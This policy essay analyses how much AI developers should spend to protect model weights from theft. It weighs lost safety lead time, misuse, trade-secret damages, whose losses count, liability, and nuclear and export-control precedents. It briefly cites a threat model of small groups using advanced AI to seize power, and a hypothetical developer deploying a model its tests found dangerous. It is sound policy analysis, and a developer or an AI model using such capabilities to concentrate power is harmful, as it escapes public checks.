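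But safety may depend on the leading company's lead over its closest competitor, rather than on the national lead. Suppose an American company is two months ahead of another American company and six months ahead of a Chinese one. It has only two months to spare before somebody overtakes it. If the Chinese company steals its model, the leader loses those two months, not six. If the Chinese company steals the second American company's model instead, the leader still has two months. The six-month lead would matter more if the US government were willing to make American companies slow down, because it can't order a company in China to do the same.

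A leader may also use its lead for something other than safety, such as winning customers or getting further ahead. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical leading developer whose tests show that a new model is dangerous. The company uses the model for its own AI research anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will build a similar one. The scenario was written to test government planning, so it isn't evidence of what a company would do. It could also support the case for a longer lead, which might have removed the company's justification for using the model.

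The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging real case. Holloway finds no substantive discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from Hiroshima until talks at the United Nations began in June 1946. The talks failed, and he doubts that Stalin would have given up building a bomb in any case. AI developers have done somewhat better, at least on a small scale. OpenAI, for example, has accepted slower releases in exchange for stricter controls. It seems fair to assume that a leader would use some of its extra time for safety, but nobody knows how much.

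Others worry more about a leader that stays far ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A country with a long enough lead might also dominate other countries. Some of the atomic spies reasoned similarly. They thought the way to prevent a nuclear war was to make sure no nation had a monopoly, the historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine. If an unchecked leader is the greater danger, a theft that shortens its lead could make the world safer.

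This argument is a reasonable case against monopoly but a weaker one for tolerating theft. The thief decides who gets the model, and may be a government with fewer checks on its power than the developer has. A foreign rival with an equal model could make it harder for the leader's country to coerce others, but would do little to protect that country's own citizens from a coup. Legislators or courts could limit a developer's power without handing its model to anyone. A theft from the leader seems more likely to increase the danger than reduce it, though the effect could be small and the evidence is poor.

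### A worked price for four months

The price of lost safety time is

months of lead lost × cut in the chance of catastrophe per month × loss from the catastrophe

Suppose a theft costs the leader four months, each of which would have cut the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The price is

4 × 0.0001 × $50 trillion = $20 billion

A loss of $50 trillion is equivalent to about 3.5 million deaths at the official US value of $14.2 million each. The catastrophe is therefore several times as deadly as Covid-19 was in the United States, but far less deadly than human extinction.

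At $20 billion, lost safety time costs about 30 times as much as the $0.67 billion of misuse in the earlier example. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3% would avert $400 million of this harm a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $4 billion a year on it.

The 1 in 10,000 is the weakest number in this calculation. The four months has some basis in the measured lag of open-weight models, and a range of three to nine months would change the price only from $15 billion to $45 billion. The $50 trillion is partly a matter of choice, since the analyst can decide what size of catastrophe to ask about. Nobody has measured how much a month of lead reduces the chance of one, and the price changes in direct proportion:

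| Cut in the chance of catastrophe per month of lead | Price of four lost months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in a million | $0.2 billion |
| None | $0 |

With the 1-in-a-million figure, the most the developer would have to spend on the same measure falls from $4 billion to $40 million a year.

Splitting the number up makes the guesswork easier to see. The leader might spend a tenth of its extra time on safety, and a full month of safety work might cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, so each extra month would cut it by 1 in 10,000. Someone who knows the company could dispute the tenth, perhaps by looking at how long it has delayed past models. The 1 in 1,000 depends on whether more testing would find a fatal flaw and whether the company could then fix it, and no developer has had a catastrophe that would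 provide evidence on either.

The number could also be negative. If each month of lead also raised the chance of an equally costly seizure of power by 1 in 5,000, twice the benefit to safety, then losing four months would appear to do $20 billion of good. Few people would accept this as a reason to neglect security, and the developer would still have to count the harm from misuse of the stolen weights. But an analyst who adds $20 billion to the harm of every theft is taking a side in the dispute over whether long leads are beneficial, and should at least show that figure separately.

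### When security uses up the lead

Security measures can also shorten a lead, because they slow research. For example, Brundage notes that limiting how many employees can handle the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. He warns that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect.

Whether a security measure lengthens the leader's lead can be checked without putting a price on a month. If a theft shortens the lead by four months, cutting the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3% saves an average of 0.08 months of lead a year, or about 2.4 days. A measure that achieves this but slows the leader's research by 1% loses about 3.7 days a year, so it shortens the lead on average, though it might still be worth taking to prevent misuse. If the measure instead cut the chance of theft from 50% to 30%, it would save about 24 days a year, enough to offset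 a slowdown of up to about 6.7%.

The public's share of this loss should be subtracted from the benefit. The revenue a developer loses by releasing its model later is its own cost, but if it also has less time for safety, other people bear some of the risk. Brundage still thinks weights are a good target for strong protection, because almost everyone who works with a model can do so without direct access to them. A measure also does less to change who is ahead if all the leading developers adopt it together. He suggests that governments help pay for research into secure systems that don't slow anyone down, since these would be useful to every developer.

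## Whose losses count?

The worked examples so far put the harm from one theft at about $20 billion in lost safety time and $0.67 billion in misuse. Both figures include losses worldwide. A developer that counted only its own losses would get a much smaller figure, and a government might count only losses at home. Economists call this the question of standing, meaning whose gains and losses an analysis counts at all.

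### What a stolen secret costs its owner

American courts regularly put a price on stolen know-how. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can recover its actual loss plus any gain to the thief that the loss does not already cover. That gain may include the development costs the thief avoided. Alternatively, the owner can claim a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what the thief would have paid for a licence.

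These methods can give wildly different answers, as in the Second Circuit's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Ltd. v. TriZetto Grp., Inc.* (2023). TriZetto sells software called Facets to health insurers and competes with other firms for the work of installing and upgrading it. Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's secrets to carry out an upgrade for one large customer. The litigation produced these estimates:

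| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Syntel's profit from the upgrade | $0.8 million |
| TriZetto's lost profit | $8.5 million |
| Fall in TriZetto's prices (jury at the retrial) | $70 million |
| Royalty | $142 million |
| Development costs that Syntel avoided | $285 million |

The first jury awarded the $285 million, but the appeals court threw this out because TriZetto had suffered no harm beyond the $8.5 million that could justify it. TriZetto still had its secrets, Facets had gone up in value, and an injunction stopped Syntel from using the secrets again. The royalty was not an independent check, because TriZetto's expert had calculated it as half of the development costs. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach* describes the later $70 million verdict, which was based on price erosion, the fall in an owner's prices when it has to compete with the thief.

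Other appeals courts allow avoided costs even when the owner has lost little. In November 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of $56 million in avoided costs against Tata Consultancy Services, which had used another company's insurance software to develop its own. Faegre Drinker's *Fifth Circuit Provides Guidance on Damages and Injunctive Relief Under the DTSA* (2025) notes that the court also approved $112 million in punitive damages. Reuters' *US Supreme Court rejects Tata challenge to $168 million award* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal, which leaves the appeals courts divided. In an earlier case, Tata had to pay $280 million to Epic, a maker of health-records software. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Declines Solving Circuit Split on Awarding Avoided Costs* (2023), Epic had suffered no economic harm and Tata had gained no actual benefit.

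### What a frontier model costs to develop

A court that used avoided costs would put a high price on a frontier model, but how high is unclear. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A model's price could therefore differ tenfold depending on whether the court included a share of the earlier research. Salaries would add more. Epoch AI found in a 2024 study that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model.

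The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by about 12 in two years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds slower growth in Epoch AI's database, where the most expensive run by July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. However, developers now disclose so little that the database may be missing the largest runs. Total spending is better documented. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the cost of running models for customers.

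None of these amounts measures the harm to society. The developer keeps its model, and the thief may save much less than the developer spent. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leading companies what works could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. Z.ai, for example, spent about $216 million on research computing in a year.

The thief's savings are also a poor measure of other people's losses. A ransomware gang would never have trained a frontier model, so stealing one saves it no training costs, but it might do more damage with the copy than a rival company that saves $500 million. The rival's saving is a small gain for the world as a whole, because it frees chips and electricity for other work.

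The developer loses profit, but some of that profit goes to customers through lower prices. A market price for the weights, such as a licence fee, would leave out the harm to third parties. IP Update's *Trade secret owner may pursue unjust enrichment damages despite licensing history*, on a case between the software company Versata and Ford, advises that a past licence is good evidence of damages but not a ceiling on them. A court would have few such licences to consult, because developers of closed models rarely license their weights without restrictions.

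### Models that nobody builds

Theft can also do economic harm that appears in nobody's accounts. If developers expect thieves to copy their models, some projects will no longer be worth starting, and customers will never get the products. Suppose a developer would spend $10 billion on a new model and expects $12 billion in revenue, but a theft would take away a third of that revenue. With a 5% chance of theft, expected revenue falls to $11.8 billion and the project still goes ahead. With a 50% chance, it falls to $10 billion, which leaves no profit. If customers would have valued the model at $20 billion more than they paid for it, cancelling the project costs them $20 billion.

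The loss from reduced investment is small while thefts are rare but could be large if they became routine. A single theft adds to this loss only by changing what developers expect. So far, copying doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, despite the large-scale distillation that American agencies allege. This is weak evidence of how theft would affect investment, because distillation usually transfers less than a copy of the weights would. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might regard some of the lost investment as a benefit.

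### Do the thief's gains count?

A company that steals a model gains from it, and a strict sum of everyone's gains and losses would include that gain. In 1986 the policy scholars Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae raised the general problem of standing, or whose gains and losses an analysis should count, including whether it should count the gains of criminals. The economist Richard Zerbe has argued that cost-benefit analysis should follow the law, under which thieves have no right to what they take. That seems the better rule for model weights, because if the thief's gains counted, a developer would have less need to protect its weights when a thief would gain more from them.

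In the Syntel case the choice would hardly matter, since counting Syntel's $0.8 million profit as a gain would reduce the loss only from $8.5 million to $7.7 million. It matters much more when a theft mainly moves profit from one company to another.

The gains of innocent users are harder to exclude. Someone who knowingly downloads stolen files has little better claim than the thief, but a small company's customers may not know that its service runs on a leaked model. If a million such people each gained $20 a month for four months, they would gain $80 million in total.

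HSE's accounting rules would exclude this gain, because the users, not the developer, would bear its loss. A government deciding whether to subsidise security should probably include it. But a gain of $80 million would barely change an estimate of $20 billion, so including it matters mainly for models with little potential for harm.

### Why the developer's own losses reduce the cost

A security measure might cost $216 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer itself $800 million, the measure would save it an average of $16 million a year. Under HSE's rules, this saving is deducted from the cost rather than multiplied by the disproportion factor as a benefit, which leaves a net cost of $200 million a year.

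This rule can decide whether a developer must buy a measure. Suppose another measure also costs $216 million but saves the developer $40 million a year and everyone else $10 million. The net cost is $176 million. With a factor of 10 applied to everyone else's $10 million, the developer would have to spend at most $100 million, so it may decline. If its own $40 million also counted as a benefit, the limit would be $500 million, and the developer would have to buy the measure mainly to protect its own profits. The factor is meant to protect people from a risk that somebody else creates, and a company already has reason to protect its own revenue without a legal duty.

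HSE makes an exception for equipment that protects the public, such as a plant that treats hazardous waste. A company might have to count the avoided cost of rebuilding such a plant as a benefit, which the factor then multiplies, and HSE accepts that this may bias the result towards safety. By analogy, a developer might have to count the avoided cost of rebuilding its misuse monitoring after a theft. HSE also counts savings on emergency services, evacuation and decontamination as benefits. A government's savings on protecting hospitals and power companies from a stolen model seem to belong with these.

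On the other hand, HSE does not require companies to consider their reputation, share price or market share. These would probably account for most of a developer's losses, so the developer could argue for deducting less than the full $16 million. That would make little difference in this example, because the cost would rise from $200 million to at most $216 million.

### Who pays for too little security?

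Suppose a theft would do $21 billion of harm to other people, roughly the total of the earlier worked prices. The same 2-point cut in the chance of theft would save them an average of $420 million a year, but a developer that considered only its own losses would pay no more than $16 million for it. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Here outsiders bear more than 96% of the loss, so a developer left to itself would buy far too little security.

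Better security at one developer may send the thief to a competitor with an equally capable model, which benefits the first developer but leaves the public no safer. Estimates of how much a security measure reduces the chance of theft should therefore cover every model that would serve the thief equally well. A measure is then worth more if all the leading developers adopt it.

One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should be responsible when others misuse their systems, as nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if they fail to take adequate security measures. They also cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not equipping the tug with a working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, a developer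 with poor security might still be liable even if its competitors' security was just as poor.

Even if a court applied this reasoning to weights, it might demand less than the gross disproportion test does. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the same comparison with a disproportion factor of 1.

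Liability also works poorly when damages could exceed what the company owns. Suppose the $21 billion is an average: 99% of thefts do $1 billion of harm and 1% do $2 trillion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay for the $2 trillion disaster, so the damages it can expect to pay per theft are only about

0.99 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $100 billion ≈ $2 billion

That is less than a tenth of the expected harm. The security measure would save the developer $40 million a year in damages and $16 million in other losses, still far less than its cost of $216 million.

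In practice the damages would probably be lower still. Victims would have to show that an attacker used the stolen model and that poor security allowed the theft, and some thefts may go undetected. A court also seems unlikely to award damages for a lost month of safety testing.

Compulsory insurance could help victims without removing the gap. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues note that this ensures quick compensation, but an accident can still do more harm than the cap covers.

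Where the developer does have to pay damages, an analyst has to avoid counting the same loss twice. The $420 million already includes the victims' losses, so if the developer also subtracted the $40 million in damages from its costs, that part of the harm would appear on both sides of the calculation.

### Foreign losses and the price of carbon

American officials have argued for years about whether to count harm to foreigners, mostly in connection with climate change. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Lisa Friedman of the New York Times reports that the government put it at $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden.

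The Obama and Biden figures counted damage around the world, while the first Trump administration's counted only damage to the United States. This explains only part of the difference between the figures, because the three administrations also discounted future damage at different rates, and Biden's economists used newer research.

The general rules for American cost-benefit analysis, set out in the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Circular A-4, have gone back and forth too. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, the 2023 version took a global view in some cases. It told agencies to consider all relevant effects of a regulation, including those resulting from its impact on foreign entities, which could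 include effects on American strategic interests. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version.

In May 2025 the White House told agencies that the occasions for pricing greenhouse gases would be "few to none" (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy*, 2025). Argus Media reports that when a law requires a price, agencies should do the minimum and count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. According to NTD's *Trump Admin Repeals Obama-Era Finding for Climate Regulation* (2026), in February 2026 the administration repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for regulating them. Officials have had even less occasion to use a carbon price since then.

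The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes the dispute over whether to value climate damage globally. Supporters argue that damage abroad can also affect Americans, and that other countries may cut their own emissions in return. Opponents think federal analyses should focus on effects at home, and they doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* supports action on climate change but argues that its benefits, at home or abroad, cannot be meaningfully expressed in money.

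The arguments for a global value also apply to stolen weights. Harm abroad can spread back, since a cyberattack on one country can hit companies in many others, as NotPetya did. But the carbon dispute is about how a government should treat foreigners when it makes rules on behalf of its own citizens, while the gross disproportion test puts a duty on whoever creates a risk. HSE's checklist counts lower risks to workers, the public and the wider community, and does not mention nationality. A mine owner could hardly have defended a loose roof on the grounds that the miners were foreign. Counting everyone seems closer to the purpose of the test, at least for deaths and injuries.

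### One measure, three boundaries

Suppose that $7 billion of the $21 billion in harm to others falls in the developer's own country. The $216 million measure then averts $140 million a year at home, or $420 million worldwide. Its net cost is $200 million in either case.

| Whose losses count, besides the deducted $16 million | Yearly benefit | Most the developer must spend at factor 1 | Most the developer must spend at factor 3 |
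|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else's | $0 | $0 (fails) | $0 (fails) |
| The developer's country | $140 million | $140 million (fails) | $420 million (passes) |
| The world | $420 million | $420 million (passes) | $1.26 billion (passes) |

If only losses at home count, the measure passes with any factor above about 1.43. Even the factor of 2 that HSE's nuclear inspectors use for low risks to the public would therefore make it compulsory, whether the boundary is national or worldwide. The choice of boundary would matter more under plain proportionality, with a factor close to 1, or for a small country that would suffer, say, only 2% of the harm. That country's share of the benefit would be $8.4 million a year, too little to justify the measure even at a factor of 10.

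The same numbers show why reciprocity matters. Suppose three identical countries each have a developer that could adopt the measure for $200 million, and each adoption averts $140 million of harm in every one of the three countries. At a factor of 1, a government that counts only losses at home rejects the measure because it costs more than the domestic harm it averts. If all three governments reject it, no country gets any protection, but if all three require it, each country pays $200 million and avoids $420 million of harm. Opponents of global values can fairly reply that a country acting alone would pay $200 million for $140 million of protection, with no guarantee that the others would follow. An agreement to adopt the measure together would answer this objection, provided each country could check that the others were complying.

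Counting only one country's losses can also make the harm look larger, because an advantage that passes from one country to another cancels out in a worldwide total. An analyst who switches from national to worldwide losses therefore has to recalculate the harm instead of just adding the foreign losses.

### Does a death abroad count for less?

A worldwide total also requires valuing deaths in countries with very different incomes. Richer people can pay more for safety, so HSE raises its value for a death each year as real GDP per person grows. If the value also varied between countries in proportion to income, a death in a country with a tenth of American income would count as $1.42 million instead of $14.2 million. Economists used a gap of roughly this size in a 1995 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and some governments objected strongly.

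The argument for using lower values in poor countries is that people there have more urgent uses for $14.2 million than preventing one expected death. This makes sense when they are spending their own money, but it is much less convincing when a rich foreign company creates the risk, because the company keeps whatever it saves by not protecting the weights. Regulators also generally use the same value for rich and poor people within one country. For weight theft, using one value for everyone seems fairer. It need not be the American value, but a lower one would count American deaths for less than American agencies do now.

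The choice can change the total greatly. Suppose that half of the $14 billion in foreign harm comes from deaths valued at a quarter of the American value. At the full American value, those deaths would count as $28 billion instead of $7 billion, and the worldwide harm would double to $42 billion. With a factor of 3, the most the developer would have to spend on the measure would rise from $1.26 billion to $2.52 billion a year.

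## What changes when theft is treated as a national security threat?

Even someone who counts every death in the world still weighs total harm against cost. Governments often stop making that comparison once they see a threat to the country itself, as in Khanna's warning that theft could erase the American lead. They describe the attacker, decide how much protection would keep that attacker out, and require it, often without putting a value on the harm.

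### Safety and security on the same site

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work, oversees both safety and security at British nuclear sites. For safety it uses the gross disproportion test. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) excludes security from this framework because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary", whose planned attacks are "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many safety risks are. Unlike a worn valve, a thief responds to security measures and may try the gate if the fence is too high, so past break-ins are a poor guide to what a higher fence will achieve.

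For security, ONR relies on four factors:

- the government's current assessment of threats, including threats from insiders
- how attractive and how vulnerable each target is
- the nature of the material, the facility and the work done there
- the harm that could follow from a criminal or unauthorised act, including one aimed at sensitive information

An inspector could ask about the same things at an AI company. Intelligence agencies might know which states want the model. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be a more attractive target than one that open-weight models have already matched. The number of machines that read the weights would affect how easily someone could copy them. The inspector would describe the possible harm in words, such as "could help a small group make a pathogen", whereas the earlier example valued it at $0.33 billion.

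A lack of data can't be ONR's only reason for the exclusion, because ONR keeps rare, severe accidents in the safety framework while acknowledging that they have little history and are very difficult to quantify precisely. The difference must be the adversary, and this difference matters more for some thieves than for others. Criminals who scan the whole internet for weak passwords behave rather like a natural hazard, so a developer can estimate how often they will find one, but a state that has chosen its target is much less predictable.

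The adversary also complicates estimates of the chance of theft more than estimates of the harm. The harm from a completed theft depends on the thief's choices too, but the earlier estimates of added access and loss per event don't require forecasting how the thief got in. ONR's reasoning is therefore a good argument against trusting a figure such as a fall in the chance of theft from 5% to 3%, but a weaker argument against estimating the harm.

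### Priced costs and unpriced benefits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate. To require more than that of existing plants, it generally has to show that the extra protection is substantial and justifies the cost.

NRC has put security rules in both categories. Its central security rule describes the "design basis threat", the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* classes the 2007 version as adequate protection, so NRC did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. A broader set of security requirements followed in March 2009, and NRC classed part of it as an improvement that had to justify its cost.

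NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* for the 2009 rule estimates the cost in detail. The country's 65 nuclear power sites would spend $115.7 million at the start and then $38.7 million a year. Over 30 years, the present value of that spending is $590 million at a 7% annual discount rate, or $857 million at 3%. At the 7% rate, cybersecurity accounts for about half of the total and security drills for another quarter. NRC also subtracted $12 million that the sites would save by no longer escorting certain vehicles.

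NRC described the benefits only in words, such as a "reduced risk" to public health and more assurance that plants could resist an attack. To put a dollar value on them, it would have needed to estimate how often people would attempt sabotage, how often they would succeed with and without the rule, and how much harm a successful attack would do. A developer needs much the same estimates for weight theft. NRC concluded that the benefits justified the cost, and it may have been right, but its analysis doesn't show whether it would also have accepted a cost of $2 billion.

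The 2009 rule is one of several for which NRC calculated the costs but left the benefits unpriced:

| Rule or proposal | Net cost (7% to 3% discount rate) | How NRC classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor security (2009) | $590–857 million | Partly a cost-justified improvement |
| Workers' fitness for duty (2008) | $445–694 million | Cost-justified improvement |
| Weapons and background checks (2011) | $47–70 million | Partly adequate protection |
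| Protection of security information (2008) | $16–19 million | Partly adequate protection |
| Aircraft impact assessment (2009) | $5–6 million | Partly an administrative exemption |

The rule on security information is the closest parallel to weight security because it protects documents instead of buildings. Its stated benefits include greater protection of the nation's "common defense and security".

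The contrast is sharpest in a smaller proposal to make applicants for new reactors assess security at the design stage. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis of Proposed Rule, 10 CFR Parts 50, 52, and 73* (2006) estimates that one assessment would take 12 months of staff time, which comes to $192,000 at $100 an hour. The total cost to the industry over 20 years was put at $9.2 million to $12.1 million, but NRC said it could evaluate the benefits only qualitatively.

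A measure may be harder to refuse when nobody has put a dollar value on its benefits. NRC's staff did value the benefits of one safety measure, a proposed notice about fire damage to electrical circuits. The costs exceeded the benefits by $53 million to $67 million, and the commission refused to issue the notice. This is only one case, and the commissioners may have had other reasons.

The NRC turns down some security measures without pricing them. While preparing the 2009 rule, it considered petitions for armed guards at the outer entrances to plants and for armed escorts inside them, and it adopted neither. A regulator can therefore limit the security it requires without pricing each measure, though outsiders will find it hard to check whether it set the right limit.

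### Ranking harm without money

Governments also rank secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. Under a 2009 US executive order, officials classify information as Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. They must be able to identify or describe the damage but don't have to measure it. Each level has its own rules on who may see the information and how to store it.

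The levels rank losses by severity, but nobody has defined how much worse one level is than another. Suppose one measure cuts the yearly chance of a serious loss by 4 percentage points, and another at the same cost cuts the yearly chance of an exceptionally grave loss by 1 point. The second is better only if an exceptionally grave loss is more than four times as bad as a serious one, which the ranking doesn't establish. The top level also has no upper limit. Four lost months, valued at $20 billion, and the $50 trillion catastrophe behind that figure could both count as exceptionally grave.

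A developer could still use a ranking to decide which models to protect first, but would have to revise it often because a model might lose most of its value to a thief within nine months. Under the order, information usually stays secret for ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive.

The government's classification levels would not normally apply to a private company's weights, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

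### Did the American export rule put a value on weights?

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the goods and technology that need an export licence. BIS based the control on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can count, rather than on the harm a model could do.

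BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes both that harm and AI's benefits for healthcare and education qualitatively. It warns that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist mass surveillance. BIS doesn't seem to have published a dollar value for the harm that controlling weights would prevent.

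BIS might not need one, partly because of the law behind the rule. BIS quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. Because Congress has already decided that the country should keep its lead, an official applying this law can take the value of that lead as given, while an economist pricing a faster AI race has to ask whether a longer lead makes the world safer.

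But a national security purpose doesn't rule out cost-benefit analysis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that BIS analyzed the costs and benefits of another security rule, which covers the supply chain for internet-connected vehicles.

The weight rule was never enforced. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a replacement reached the White House for review in February 2026, and that BIS intended to rescind only portions of the original. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, calls the rule defunct. But after GAO's decision in May 2026,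 the law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the rule remained legally in effect because the department had taken no valid action to exempt them from it.

Export licensing doesn't directly prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses theft more directly. It directs defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on protecting their AI from hackers and insiders. The plan doesn't set a minimum level of protection for developers, so American policy currently provides neither a price nor a required level.

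### Reasons to leave out the price

*The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) suggests that the nuclear examples are typical. It reports that American security rules had largely not received the benefit-cost analysis that agencies routinely do for transport, environmental and safety rules. One reason officials gave was that the probabilities and consequences are complex or poorly understood. A RAND report on identity documents at US land borders similarly found the available data and methods inadequate for a cost-benefit analysis of terrorism rules.

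Attackers who adapt make this difficulty worse. If a developer secures its weights, a state might try to steal the techniques used to train them. According to another RAND report, these techniques are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An analyst who assumes that securing the weights prevents the whole harm would therefore overstate the benefit. However, adaptation also undermines a required level of protection, since a developer could meet that level for its weights and still lose the techniques. Adaptation is a reason to estimate the benefit cautiously, but it hardly justifies ignoring the cost.

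Secrecy is a better reason not to estimate the risk, at least for a private company. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has recruited someone at a developer, or that it has no interest in the developer. The agency can tell the company which attacker to prepare for without revealing how it knows. Without the agency's information, a developer's own estimate of the chance of theft could be badly wrong. But officials who have that information could run the calculation themselves and publish only the conclusion, so secrecy affects who should estimate the risk more than whether anyone should.

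Some of the losses from theft are political. A theft might make allies less willing to share secrets, or weaken a government in negotiations over AI. Economists could put a monetary value on these losses, but it would mostly reflect their own view of what the country should want. Voters may reasonably prefer to leave that judgment to elected politicians, who would still need to know what the protection costs to decide whether it is worth having.

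### Where does the spending stop?

The gross disproportion test limits what a developer must spend, but treating theft as a national security threat sets no such limit by itself, because officials can always imagine a stronger attacker.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart make this criticism of American counterterrorism spending. In a 2011 essay for Slate, they calculated that, to be justified, the increase in homeland security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have to prevent 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to explode. The Cato Institute (2011), a libertarian think tank, summarizes their book as finding that most of what the Department of Homeland Security does costs more than it saves.

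Mueller and Stewart's result depends on the size of the attack. They assumed that a Times Square bomb would do about $100 million of harm, so 1,667 of them a year would do $167 billion. Preventing a single $1 trillion attack about once every six years would avert as much harm. A weaker objection is that attacks may be rare because the spending works. Their method partly allows for this by asking how many attacks there would have to be without the spending, and more than four a day is hard to believe.

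Weight theft could be more like the second case, since most of the estimated harm comes from unlikely catastrophes. Mueller and Stewart's result therefore doesn't show that developers spend too much on security. But it does show that officials who think only about the threat can consider a measure essential even if it would look wasteful once someone compared its expected benefit with its cost.

A required level of protection also hides the price it implies. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, argue that citizens are owed a transparent account of what security measures achieve and sacrifice. Officials may answer that publishing the details would help attackers. That is true, but the NRC kept nuclear plants' security plans secret and still published the cost of its 2009 rule, down to the two-way radios, by using average costs for all sites.

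The people who describe the threat may also gain from exaggerating it. Officials are more likely to take the blame for a theft than for security costs that companies and their customers bear. A developer might exaggerate the threat from foreign spies to win subsidies or restrictions on its rivals. A developer that has to pay for its own security might instead understate the threat, because assuming a weak attacker saves it money. Analysts with either bias could distort a probability as easily as a verbal description, but putting the threat in numbers would let critics see how much the required spending depends on each number.

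Farrow and Shapiro suggest moving security rules gradually towards explicit cost-benefit analysis, and they expect the change to be difficult. For weight theft, it seems reasonable to start by publishing the costs, which are the easier half of the analysis. The NRC's experience suggests that a regulator can do this long before anyone agrees on the benefits.

### Choosing an attacker to withstand

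A developer can adopt the most useful part of the national security approach, which is specifying the attacker, and still weigh costs. RAND's 2024 report defines its five security levels by the attacker each is meant to stop. The level 3 attacker is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on the theft. At level 4 it is about a hundred people with a year and $10 million, and at level 5 about a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion. These dollar figures are the attackers' budgets, so a developer can use the levels without valuing the harm.

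Researchers have begun to turn the levels into lists of security measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from an American government catalogue to defend against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack methods that such thieves could feasibly use, and RAND thinks a developer could implement the controls within six to 12 months.

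Once the developer has chosen which attacker to stop, it can compare ways of doing so by cost. Suppose security testers conclude that two packages would each stop a level 4 attacker. One costs $300 million a year and slows research enough to cost the developer another $80 million a year. The other costs $350 million a year and doesn't slow research. The developer should buy the second, which saves $30 million a year, and it can make that choice without knowing whether a theft would do $1 billion or $100 billion of harm. A third package that costs $100 million a year but stops only criminals would not qualify, even if it averted more harm per dollar.

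The testers' judgment matters a great deal, because the comparison would favor a cheap package that only appears to meet the level. Without some outside check, a developer could declare that it had reached level 4. Another RAND study looked at how nuclear, chemical and healthcare regulators get companies to follow security standards, as a guide for frontier AI.

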